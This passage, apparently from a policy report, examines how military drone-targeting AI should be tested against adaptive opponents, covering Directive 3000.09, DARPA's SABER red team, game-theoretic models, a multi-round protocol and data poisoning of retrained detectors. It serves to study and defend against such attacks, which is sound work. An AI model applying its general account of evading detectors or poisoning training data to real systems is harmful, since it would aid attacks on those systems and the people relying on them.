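A developer who tested each countermeasure separately would report detection rates above 90%, even though an opponent could hide more than half the trucks by using both.

Finally, an opponent learns from one encounter to the next. Suppose each new paint scheme has an independent 10% chance of defeating a detector. In a fixed test of ten schemes, nine would fail on average, which might satisfy the developer. But an army that tries ten schemes has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works, and it can then use that scheme on every truck. Measuring the effect of this learning requires a test with several rounds, in which the developer can also respond.

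### What fixed tests are good for

Fixed tests are still useful. If a system fails one, it is vulnerable, because an opponent can repeat what the testers did, though passing is weaker evidence that it is robust. Many failures also occur without an opponent. Simulated weather and lighting were enough to weaken Woo and Lee's car detector, and a buyer would want to know that before paying experts to design an attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises researchers for relying on non-adaptive attacks but still considers such attacks valuable as a baseline.

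Fixed test sets are also cheaper to use. Once people have labelled the pictures, a developer can rerun the whole set on every new version of the software. An adaptive test needs a new search each time, and often a specialist to design it. *AutoDojo* reports only single estimates without error margins, because one full run was already expensive. A single success proves that an attack is possible, but it doesn't show which of two similar defences is better. With a fixed set of 1,000 independent pictures and a detection rate of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a developer can detect a fairly small difference between two versions.

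Fixed tests are also repeatable, while results from adaptive tests can be hard to compare over time. At 65,536 visits, the best attack in the table on KataGo's December 2023 network won 27% of games, and the one on the May 2024 network won 56%. The newer network had trained on more examples of attacks, so the win rate probably rose because the attack was better, not because the network was weaker. Measuring how much the attack and the network each contributed would require running the same attacks on both networks.

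Old attacks belong in a fixed test even after a developer has corrected the weakness they exploited. Retraining a network on a new disguise can make it forget an earlier one, and an opponent may go back to one that worked before. After nine rounds of retraining, the Go program could still beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues could confirm this only because they had kept those adversaries and played them again.

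## How armed forces test these systems now

Armed forces test weapons against people who play the enemy, but how freely those people can respond depends on the stage of testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use it in conditions as close to combat as a test range allows. After fielding, testers check each update and watch for changes on the battlefield that could make earlier results outdated.

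Developmental testing mostly represents the opponent as a list of countermeasures, such as a jammer of a certain power or a set of camouflage nets. Operational testing often includes an opposing force, soldiers who can choose when to jam and where to hide their vehicles. They can adapt, but only for the days or weeks of the exercise, and safety rules restrict them because, for example, strong GPS jamming can affect nearby civilian aircraft. Once a weapon is in use in a war, the enemy supplies the countermeasures, but in peacetime nobody does unless the armed forces keep paying a team to attack each new version.

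Continual updates have a precedent in electronic warfare, where air forces have made them for decades. A warplane's radar-warning receiver compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of known radars. When an opponent's radar starts to transmit differently, intelligence staff record the new signal and engineers add it to the library. Testers then feed simulated signals to a receiver on the ground before squadrons load the update. Opponents keep some radar settings secret until a war starts, so the library may lack the signals that matter most on the first day.

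A similar routine could deliver new versions of a neural network, but checking them is harder. Adding a radar to the library usually leaves the other entries unchanged, whereas retraining can change a network's output for any image, so testers also have to repeat the old tests.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive's definition of failure covers jamming, spoofing and decoys. If a weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", much as air forces already do with radar libraries.

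The directive puts no number on any of these requirements, such as how many countermeasures testers should try, how long the opposing team gets to learn, or how many days count as rapid. A developer who needed three months to retrain a network might pass, although both sides in Ukraine often change equipment within weeks. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that the original directive used "ensure" where the current one has "provide sufficient confidence", and he calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test can prove that an opponent will never find a countermeasure that works.

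In practice, senior officials decide whether a weapon that selects its own targets meets the directive. Three must approve it before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. Outsiders can't easily check how strict these officials are. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed this review, and after the directive's 2023 update the department still wouldn't discuss which weapons had gone through it (DefenseScoop, 2023).

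Many of the drones in this war would not need senior approval. An FPV drone with terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous if the pilot picks the target, so it still needs testing but not the senior review. A drone that attacks any tank of a certain model counts as autonomous, because under the directive, choosing a type of target is not the same as choosing a target. Some defensive weapons that an operator supervises are also exempt from the review. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It therefore appears not to cover a reconnaissance drone that supplies coordinates for a strike, even though an opponent can defeat the strike by deceiving that drone.

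A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if it faces countermeasures that "substantially differ" from those the officials considered, enough to put it outside the original approval. It isn't clear whether zebra stripes on trucks would qualify. If they did, the two approvals could take longer than the stripes stay useful. Otherwise, a developer could keep updating the weapon under an approval from before the opponent adapted. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

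The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In late July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated the update as pending. No new text appears to have come out since, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. Some of its testing rules could also become law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

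The directive leaves most details of AI testing to others. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on test practices, while the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees standards for realistic operational tests. DOT&E also approves the test plans for major weapons and decides when an update needs more testing.

### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 that month to 30 in June, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). The number rose to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to 4, then back up to 5.

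The office also oversees fewer weapons, with 173 programmes on its list in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 265 the year before. The number of programmes per post rose only from about 3.0 before the cuts to 3.8 in January 2026 because a third of the programmes had left the list. Some had been cancelled or merged, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight.

The cuts affected the expertise needed to test systems against an adaptive opponent. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports gaps in fields such as electronic warfare. Staff told GAO that they now oversee weapons in areas they don't know well, and that troops are more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also worry that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some operational tests. The staff have an interest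 in the size of their own office, but they also have direct knowledge of its work.

Hegseth wrote in a memo quoted by Military Times (2025) that the Pentagon's testing-oversight office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of good weapons. He expected the staff cuts to save $300 million a year. Former officials told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, because the armed services run the tests themselves. This is a reasonable defence of the cuts when a weapon's requirements already include the right threats, but a second opinion is more useful when they leave out a jammer or decoy that the enemy has, because the service that wrote the requirements is less likely to notice the omission.

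In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, posted on Senator Elizabeth Warren's website, the signatories called the decision "costly and reckless" and complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify it. By then, DOT&E was studying whether its staffing matched its workload.

### Did the 2026 drone competitions include an opponent?

The Pentagon's largest recent trials of small attack drones are competitions called Gauntlets. They are part of the Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort to buy more than 200,000 cheap drones by January 2028. The Pentagon invited 25 companies to the first, which began at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026. West (2026) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that winning companies then work with military test units and change their drones weekly or monthly.

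Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that the Pentagon ranked entrants by combining their manufacturing capacity, their drones' performance on missions, and ratings from soldiers who flew the drones after two hours of training. These are sensible measures for a weapon that troops will use up by the thousand, but a drone could do well on all three and still be easy to jam.

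Companies each entered 20 drones in the June qualifiers for the second Gauntlet, according to the Pentagon. The main event was to follow later in the summer, with 120 drones per company. UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* says it would add night flights and more complex urban and confined settings. The announced additions don't include jamming, decoys or disguised targets. Organisers may have used some of these without announcing it, but the published rankings aren't evidence that the drones resist them.

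Adding countermeasures would also leave fewer drones to test each condition. If a company flew 20 drones once each and all 20 hit, the true hit rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. With 120 hits out of 120, it could be no lower than about 97.5%. But testing by day and by night, in open country and in town, and with jamming, with decoys and with neither would divide 120 drones into 12 groups of 10. If all ten in a group hit, the true rate for that combination of conditions could still be as low as 74%.

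An earlier, smaller trial in June 2025 did include jamming. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology, invited five companies to a range in Alaska to fly against simulated electronic warfare. Defense News (2025) reported that for most of them it was the first flight outside a laboratory setting. Several had trouble at first tracking targets and following their routes, partly because of the jamming, but improved within the four days. The trial was part of Artemis, a project to find cheap long-range strike drones that can cope with jamming and spoofing. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* quotes Trent Emeneker, who leads several of the unit's autonomy projects, as saying of American drones that "we are just really far behind".

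### From GARD to SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has studied attacks on machine learning for years. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019, funded defences against adversarial examples and shared software for testing them. GARD belongs to the same line of research as the image attacks in the previous section, and most of that research took place in laboratories or simulations.

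DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to assess military AI under field conditions. *SABER* explains that researchers have usually tested patches and similar attacks in surroundings far more orderly than a battlefield. Nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the agency considers the risk to fielded systems "largely unknown". Military AI could be more vulnerable than commanders think, or mud, distance and haste could defeat most of the attacks. The programme aims to find out by building a red team, a group of specialists who attack a system to expose its weaknesses.

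The team is to attack autonomous ground and air vehicles of kinds that could enter service within one to three years. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle comes from an off-road driving programme called RACER and uses colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The aircraft carries colour and thermal cameras. Attackers have to consider effects on several sensors, so they can't rely on fooling one camera while another still works. DARPA will combine the chosen participants into one team, and it welcomes specialists in hacking and in physical objects that confuse sensors.

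SABER will also give the attackers different amounts of information about the system under test. This could show how much an opponent gains from capturing a drone and extracting its network, compared with only watching the drone fly. Encryption and anti-tamper measures would be a good defence if the attacks worked only with full access, but would achieve little if the attacks worked nearly as well without it.

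No results from SABER appear to be public yet. According to DARPA, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian has said there is no well-developed capability to assess AI systems already in use for such weaknesses. Even good results would need careful interpretation, because a vehicle that drives into a ditch when someone alters a sign has a different problem from a classifier that mistakes a bus for a tank.

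### Trials at the front

Ukraine tests many drones by giving them to combat units, which report back to the manufacturer. It also runs controlled trials, including one in which the V-BAT reconnaissance drone flew against seven jammers. In July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, announced Test in Ukraine, a scheme that lets foreign companies send their products, train Ukrainian troops online and receive reports on how the products performed.

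Testing at the front exposes a system to an opponent that no test range can fully imitate. Russian crews are trying to survive, so they change frequencies and paint without asking permission, and they use countermeasures together that a test planner might never have combined. A single drone flight may involve jamming, trees, smoke and a tired pilot. Soldiers also find practical faults, such as a battery that freezes or a menu that takes too long to use under fire.

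Nobody testing a drone at the front controls the conditions it flies in. If it crashes, the cause could be a jammer, a loose connector or a pilot's mistake, and the wreck is often in enemy hands. A unit may report that a drone works well only because its stretch of the front has few jammers. "Tested in combat" therefore means little unless the report includes which countermeasures were present, who flew the drones and which flights were counted.

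A combat trial is also nearly impossible to repeat. Developers can run a new network on video from an old attack and measure whether it finds a truck sooner, but the recording can't show how the truck's driver would have reacted to a different drone. The enemy also learns from each attack, so later trials of a weapon are against a better-informed opponent. And no responsible army would repeatedly send an armed drone along a busy road to measure how often its software targets a civilian bus. Testers have to measure that error with unarmed drones, recorded video or a mock-up on a range.

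### The drone that met the wrong requirements

A drone can meet its requirements and still be poorly suited to a war. Skydio's X2, an American drone, performed poorly in Ukraine, and CSIS blames its fixed radio frequencies. The drone's requirements dated from the early 2010s and didn't call for a radio that could change frequency.

The X2's software uses its cameras to avoid obstacles, but the drone's weak point was an ordinary radio link. Neither a more thorough test of its AI nor a test that followed the requirements exactly would have found the problem. An opposing team free to use a jammer could have exposed it before any drone went to Ukraine. Directive 3000.09 wouldn't have required such a team, because the X2 carries no weapon.

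Skydio staff made repeated trips to Ukraine while developing the next model, the X10D. The company says that the X10D's radio changes frequency automatically when it detects jamming, and that the drone can navigate without GPS. The new radio addresses the fault that Ukrainian users found, but an opponent can respond by jamming more of the available frequencies at once or moving the jammers closer. Skydio's description of the X10D doesn't establish how much jamming its link can survive or how long the advantage will last.

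Better requirements would have helped, but probably less than allowing testers to try threats that the requirements don't mention. A requirement to resist the jammers of 2022 would have been out of date by 2024.

### Testing first or learning in use

People who want weapons in the field quickly argue that a long test can use up the period in which a weapon works best. Those who want more testing reply that faults a test would have found will then harm soldiers and civilians. A simple example suggests that the value of a longer test depends heavily on whether it includes the right opponent.

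Suppose a unit can use 1,000 drones a month for a year. The drones hit 70% of the time, but a hidden weakness to jamming lowers this to 40% until someone fixes it. In combat, finding and fixing the weakness takes six months. A test before fielding takes three months, during which the unit has no drones.

| Choice | Drones used | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field at once, fix after six months | 12,000 | 6,600 | 55% |
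| Test for three months and fix the weakness | 9,000 | 6,300 | 70% |
| Test for three months but miss the weakness | 9,000 | 4,500 | 50% |

Fielding the drones at once gives slightly more hits but uses 3,000 more drones. The worst choice is a test without realistic jamming, because the unit waits three months and still has to find the fault in combat. If the unit could find and fix the weakness in two months of combat instead of six, fielding at once would clearly be the best choice, with 7,800 hits. The example leaves out that the opponent can study a drone once it is in use, but not while it is being tested in secret.

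The case for fielding drones quickly is strongest in Ukraine, where a manufacturer can hear about a drone's failure the next day. The United States gets little of that feedback in peacetime, when its drones sit in a warehouse, so shortening its tests would save time without bringing most of the benefit Ukraine gets from quick fielding. Exercises like the one in Alaska are a partial substitute, and the companies' progress over four days suggests that even a short exercise can be worthwhile.

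Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, made a different argument against haste in a letter to Hegseth that DefenseScoop obtained in June 2026. He wrote that an opponent might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting allied troops or civilians so that the host country restricts or withdraws American access to its bases. Gallego (2026) asks whether the Pentagon has assessed this possibility, but cites no case in which it has happened. A test based on hit rates would not detect this kind of attack, because the opponent's aim is to make the weapon hit something.

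How much testing can wait until after fielding should also depend on whether a pilot or the software chooses the target. When a pilot chooses it and the software only steers, a failure usually wastes a drone, and the manufacturer can learn from that tolerable loss. The same failure can kill people on a bus if the software chooses the target, and although a later update may prevent a repeat, it would come after those deaths.

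## How to evaluate a system against an opponent who responds

Testers control the conditions on a test range, but their opponent often works from a fixed list of countermeasures. At the front they face a real opponent but have almost no control over the conditions. A multi-round test, in which two teams take turns under agreed rules, can combine some advantages of both. Game theory helps testers choose the rules, because the same detector can do well or badly depending on who moves first and what each side knows.

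### Who moves first, what they know and what they can change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most research on defences against altered images studied toy games unrelated to any specific security problem. They want researchers to state what the attacker is trying to achieve, knows and may change, who moves first, and whether the game repeats. (In this research the "defender" owns the software, even if the software guides a weapon, and the truck crew trying to fool it is the "attacker".)

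A truck crew can make obvious changes to its vehicle but rarely has access to the network, so it works under different constraints from the attackers in most image research.

The side that moves second has an advantage. If an army painted its trucks before the developer trained the network, the developer could collect pictures of the painted trucks and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this works against any disguise chosen without regard to the model, because the disguise always produces the same kind of picture. If the developer has to release the network first, the army can search for disguises the network misses.

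### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) formalized this second order of moves as a game in *Strategic Classification*. In their example, a school notices that pupils with many books at home get better grades. If the school starts to admit pupils by the number of books, parents can buy more books.

In the game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier. A second player, Contestant, studies it and may alter their own data before classification. Each alteration carries a penalty that both players know. Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so switching from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, and Contestant makes the change only if the penalty is less than 2. Jury wants to label the original data correctly, so its best classifier is the one that does so most often after Contestant has responded.

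A truck crew is a Contestant who wants the detector to reject its truck. Suppose the detector gives trucks scores spread evenly from 60 to 100, and everything else scores from 0 to 40. Suppose also that each crew is willing to put up enough netting to lower its truck's score by 15 points. With a threshold of 58, every truck that originally scored below 73 can escape detection, which is about a third of them. With a threshold of 42, none can. A fixed test set would rate the two thresholds as equally good, because any threshold between 40 and 60 makes no mistakes on it.

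Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get close to the best classifier when the cost function has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. On spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumed cost function was partly wrong. But for general cost functions, they proved that even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding local optima, which are classifiers that no small change would improve. A developer therefore usually can't calculate the most robust detector and has to test candidates.

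Several of the model's assumptions fail in war. The developer has to guess how hard it is for crews to lower their scores. If crews in the example could lower them by 25 points instead of 15, about 18% of trucks would escape even with the threshold at 42. Crews don't normally get to study the classifier first, although Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can learn from a classifier's decisions. In the model, Contestant can change only their own data, while an army can put out decoys and tell every crew which disguise worked.

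The researchers decided against a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, because a school and a good pupil both gain when the school admits the pupil. A truck crew and the people hunting it share no such interest, so a zero-sum game is a reasonable first model of their contest.

### A game with two detectors and two disguises

Suppose an army can put either a visual or a thermal detector on each of its drones. The opponent can either paint a truck or give it a thermal cover. The table shows the share of trucks that each detector finds.

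| | Painted truck | Thermally covered truck |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detector | 30% | 90% |
| Thermal detector | 80% | 40% |

If every drone carries the visual detector, the opponent will paint every truck, and the drones will find 30%. If every drone carries the thermal detector, the opponent will use covers, and the drones will find 40%. A mixture does better as long as crews can't tell which detector an approaching drone carries. Let p be the share of drones with the visual detector. Then the drones find:

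painted trucks: 30p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 50p

covered trucks: 90p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 50p

The opponent will choose whichever disguise has the lower detection rate, so the army should make the two rates equal. That happens when 80 − 50p = 40 + 50p, or p = 0.4. With the visual detector on 40% of drones, the army finds 60% of trucks whichever disguise the opponent chooses.

The opponent can make a similar calculation. If a share q of trucks is painted, the visual detector finds 90 − 60q percent of the trucks and the thermal detector finds 40 + 40q percent. At q = 0.5, both find 60%. Neither side can improve on this result by changing its own mixture, so it is an equilibrium. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has such an equilibrium by von Neumann's minimax theorem, which *Game Theory for Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2021) applies to image classifiers.

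A test on undisguised trucks could lead the army to the worst possible choice. Suppose the visual detector finds 95% of them and the thermal detector 90%. The army would put the visual detector on every drone, and the opponent would reduce its detection rate to 30%. Adding disguised trucks to a fixed test set wouldn't solve the problem. If half of them were painted and half covered, both detectors would score 60%, and the army might conclude that the choice didn't matter.

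The game also shows which improvements are worth making. If the developer raised the thermal detector's rate on covered trucks from 40% to 60%, the equilibrium would rise from 60% to 67.5%. Better detection of undisguised trucks wouldn't change it, because every truck in the game is disguised.

Information matters as much as the detectors do.

| What the sides know | Trucks found when both play well |
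|---|---|
| Crews know which detector a drone carries before they choose a disguise | 40% |
| Neither side knows the other's choice | 60% |
| The army knows the disguise before it chooses a detector | 80% |

The game is no longer zero-sum if disguises also have drawbacks for the side using them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) recommends defining a separate cost function for each side, because an attacker's gain isn't always the defender's loss. Suppose a thermal cover slows a truck, and crews dislike this as much as a 10-point rise in the detection rate. They will prefer paint whenever the visual detector is on more than 30% of drones. If the army puts it on 31% and lets the opponent know, the opponent will paint every truck and the drones will find 64.5% of them. The army can therefore benefit from revealing the mixture, but not from revealing which drone carries which detector.

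### Retraining changes the next set of pictures

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Targeting software has a similar effect. Crews repaint the trucks it finds easily, so the next month's pictures look different.

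Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

θₖ₊₁ = the settings with the lowest average error on D(θₖ)

Perdomo and colleagues proved that under certain conditions this process settles on a stable model, which retraining would leave unchanged. The main condition is:

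ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the settings change by one unit, β measures how strongly a shift in the data alters the training signal, and γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, four retrainings reduce that distance by at least 93%.

The condition requires that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. The two-by-two game violates it because if the army raises the share of visual detectors from 39% to 41%, the opponent's best response switches from covering every truck to painting every truck. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can quickly become unstable when the response jumps like this.

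An army that always switched to the best detector against the last disguise would keep alternating between visual and thermal. The visual detector finds 90% of covered trucks, but only 30% once crews change to paint. The army then switches to thermal, which finds 80% until crews go back to covers, then 40%. If both sides respond equally fast, the average is 60%, the same as in equilibrium. If crews take one week to respond and the army takes three, the average falls to 47.5%.

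The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. In war, an army that went back to a network it had used in the spring could get different data, because enemy crews would still have the countermeasures they used against it then. The theorem also requires the error to have a single, well-curved minimum, which isn't true of neural networks in general. It therefore doesn't guarantee that enough retraining will eventually bring the contest to a stable point.

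A stable model may still perform poorly. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. A network that misses trucks under a certain kind of cover can be stable because trucks that nobody labels never enter its training data. The developer can discover the fault only with pictures from another source, such as a test team that knows where the trucks are.

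### A protocol with several rounds

Such a test could work as follows, with unarmed drones that only mark targets.

1. The buyer writes a threat model and a budget. For example, the opponent wants to get 50 supply trucks down a road, has 20 days and $300 per truck, and may use paint, netting, covers and decoys. It can watch the drones and learns which trucks they marked, but it has no access to the software.
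2. Testers measure the system on undisguised trucks, known disguises and civilian vehicles. They keep a frozen copy of the software.
3. An independent team observes the drones and responds in any way the budget allows, including by changing its routes or driving at dusk.
4. The developer receives the recordings and has a fixed time, such as 14 days, to supply an update. The clock keeps running until the update is on the drones.
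5. The teams repeat steps 3 and 4. In every round, testers also fly the frozen copy against the same trucks.
6. After the last update, a second team with the same budget attacks the system. It has had no contact with the first team, and the developer can't respond until the result is in.

The frozen copy helps show whether the detector got better or the opponent got worse. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes an experiment with a similar control. Over 20 rounds, online workers wrote sentences meant to fool language models. Their success rate stayed roughly constant against a model that never changed, but it kept falling against one that the researchers updated throughout. Without the unchanged model, the decline could have meant that the workers were getting tired or running out of ideas.

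It isn't clear how many rounds are enough. The researchers in that experiment stopped at 20 because the model's scores on separate test data had begun to level off. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that a model's progress can stall after only three rounds when data collection and training simply alternate. A buyer could continue until the results change little for two or three rounds in a row. But a plateau may mean only that this team has run out of ideas, so the protocol needs the second team. Similarly, Tseng and colleagues' Go program resisted the adversaries from all nine rounds of training and then lost to a new one.

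DARPA's SABER programme, described in the previous section, covers roughly the opponent's half of this protocol. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a red team that attacks a ground vehicle for nine months and then a drone for nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9 of each period. DARPA says the red team will learn from the experiments but will have no back-and-forth with the system's developers. The developers will receive feedback, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme's scope. SABER could therefore measure how quickly an opponent learns, but not how quickly a developer recovers.

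Evaluators can simulate both sides cheaply in software. *Ares* (2022) is a framework for simulated contests in which attacker and defender can both change their behaviour. The attacker may lose points if the defender detects it, so it can learn to hide an attack among harmless queries. Similarly, a truck crew might try a new cover on just one truck in a convoy to avoid revealing it too early.

### What to record

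Time to defeat is the time from a system's first use until countermeasures reduce its performance below a stated level. Cost to defeat is what the opponent spent to achieve this. Recovery time starts when performance falls below that level. The table shows an invented record for a detector that counts as defeated when its performance falls below 60% and as recovered when it returns to 75%.

| Stage | Trucks found after opponent's response | Time to defeat | Cost per truck | Trucks found after update | Recovery time | Civilian vehicles marked |
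|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | – | – | – | 88% | – | 2% |
| Round 1 | 41% | 6 days | $40 | 79% | 12 days | 3% |
| Round 2 | 52% | 11 days | $150 | 76% | 9 days | 5% |
| Round 3 | 63% | Over 20 days | Over $300 | 77% | – | 8% |
| Second team | 47% | 8 days | $90 | No update | – | 8% |

Much of the detector's improvement over the three rounds was probably specific to the first team's ideas, because the second team needed only eight days and $90 per truck to defeat it. The detector still did somewhat better than in round 1, when the first team needed six days and $40 per truck. The three rounds alone would have suggested that it was becoming very hard to defeat.

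The last column shows how the improvement put other road users at greater risk. On a road with 20 military and 180 civilian vehicles, the original detector would mark about 18 military and 4 civilian vehicles. The final version would mark about 15 military and 14 civilian vehicles.

Combining these measures into one score can hide important differences. SABER's main measure is the red team's effectiveness, R. In Bastian's formula, P is the share of the system's performance that remains under attack, and T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. The weights θ add up to 1:

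R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

With equal weights, a quick and cheap attack that leaves 90% of performance intact (P = 0.9, T = 0.1, C = 0.1) gets an R of about 2.7. A slower and more expensive attack that leaves only 20% (P = 0.2, T = 0.5, C = 0.4) gets exactly the same R. A commander would want to know which attack the team had found, but couldn't tell from R alone.

Harm to third parties also needs a separate test, because an opponent may want to cause a specific mistake rather than any mistake. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* calls this a targeted attack. In an additional round, the team would try to make a drone mark a civilian or allied vehicle, the danger that Senator Gallego raised.

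### A precedent from malware detection

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) ran a contest like this with harmful Android apps in *More Is Never Less*. They trained 18 detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month until the end of 2024. Each month, a simulated analyst labelled 400 new apps, usually the ones a detector was least sure about, and the detector learned from those labels. The researchers reported results for the last 30 months.

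The attacker disguised malware by adding up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The malware kept working, but in many detectors the harmless code outweighed the evidence of harm. The researchers tried five versions of the attack, from random additions to one that used full knowledge of the detector.

They compared three settings. In the first, nobody attacked. In the second, the attacker disguised malware every month, but the disguised apps never entered the training data. In the third, the disguised apps replaced the originals in the pool the analyst chose from, so detectors could learn from the attacks. The table gives results for six detectors against the attacker with full knowledge. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of malware a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Evasion is the share of detected malware that the attacker then got past the detector.

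| Detector | F1 with no attacker | Evasion without learning from attacks | Evasion with learning from attacks | F1 with learning from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |
| TIF | 39.6 | 100% | 96.7% | 1.9 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% | 55.4% | 17.4 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 100% | 26.0% | 32.3 |
| DeepSets, open vocabulary | 48.1 | 96.5% | 24.5% | 36.7 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.4 |

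The detectors compare differently in each setting. With no attacker, TIF looks slightly better than MalSets. When the attacker adapts but the detectors can't learn from it, Drebin, TIF, DeepDrebin and DRMD all appear to perform equally badly. Only the last setting, where the detectors can learn, distinguishes them, because DRMD recovers much of its performance and Drebin recovers none. A buyer who tested these detectors against an adaptive attacker without letting them respond would miss this difference.

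MalSets, the researchers' own design, can't be evaded in this way because it keeps the strongest evidence of harm in an app, and nothing the attacker adds can lower the score. But it also can't use signs of harmlessness, and its F1 with no attacker is about 20% lower than that of the similar DeepSets model in the table. If F1 were simply averaged over months with and without attacks, DeepSets would score higher unless attacks took up more than about 85% of the time, so the most robust detector is not always the best one to buy.

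This guarantee doesn't apply to trucks. It holds only if the attacker adds things and removes nothing, but a tarpaulin removes evidence by hiding the truck's shape. A detector whose score could only rise as features are added would also be easy to fool with decoys, since an opponent could add suspicious features to a harmless object.

The study also lacks a second team. The attacker in the last setting used one method throughout, so the recovery of DRMD and DeepSets shows that they learned to resist that method. The Go experiments give reason to expect that a new kind of attack would do better.

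### When the opponent supplies the training data

A developer who retrains on pictures from the front is training on scenes that the opponent arranged. Doing this deliberately to make a model worse is called data poisoning. Suppose staff label 300 pictures as striped trucks, but 100 of them show striped wooden decoys. The retrained network may treat stripes as a strong sign of a truck. The opponent can then stop painting stripes on its trucks and paint them on sheds instead.

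An opponent can also keep useful examples out of the training data. In a variation on their last setting, Herzog and colleagues let the attacker continue until the detector was so confident in its mistake that the app was unlikely to reach the analyst. Evasion rose from 82.9% to 90.9% against a detector called HCC, but fell from 26.0% to 20.7% against DRMD. The researchers didn't test deliberate poisoning, and they acknowledge that MalSets might be vulnerable to it.

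The protocol can cover this if its rules let the opposing team plan for the developer's update. In one round, the team could place objects it expects the developer to photograph, then exploit the result in the next. DARPA says SABER will test poisoned data pipelines, but doesn't guarantee that the developers will retrain on the poisoned data. If they don't, the experiment can't measure how much damage the poison would have done.

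Developers can check new labels against other evidence, such as whether the object ever moved. They can also label a random sample of pictures to catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence, and reject an update that does worse on older pictures. These checks take time, and if they add four days to a 12-day recovery, the opponent has gained four days even if it never managed to poison any data.

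### Objections to the protocol

A red team may be much weaker than a real enemy. Breaking Defense (2022) described a Pentagon report that found the red teams that attack military computer networks had too little time, too few tools and unrealistic rules of engagement. DefenseScoop's *Rapid loss of talent contributing to DOD cyber shortfalls* reported that a lack of staff and resources still limited tests against teams playing hostile states. Both accounts cover computer networks in the early 2020s, but a team that plays an enemy army could have the same problems.

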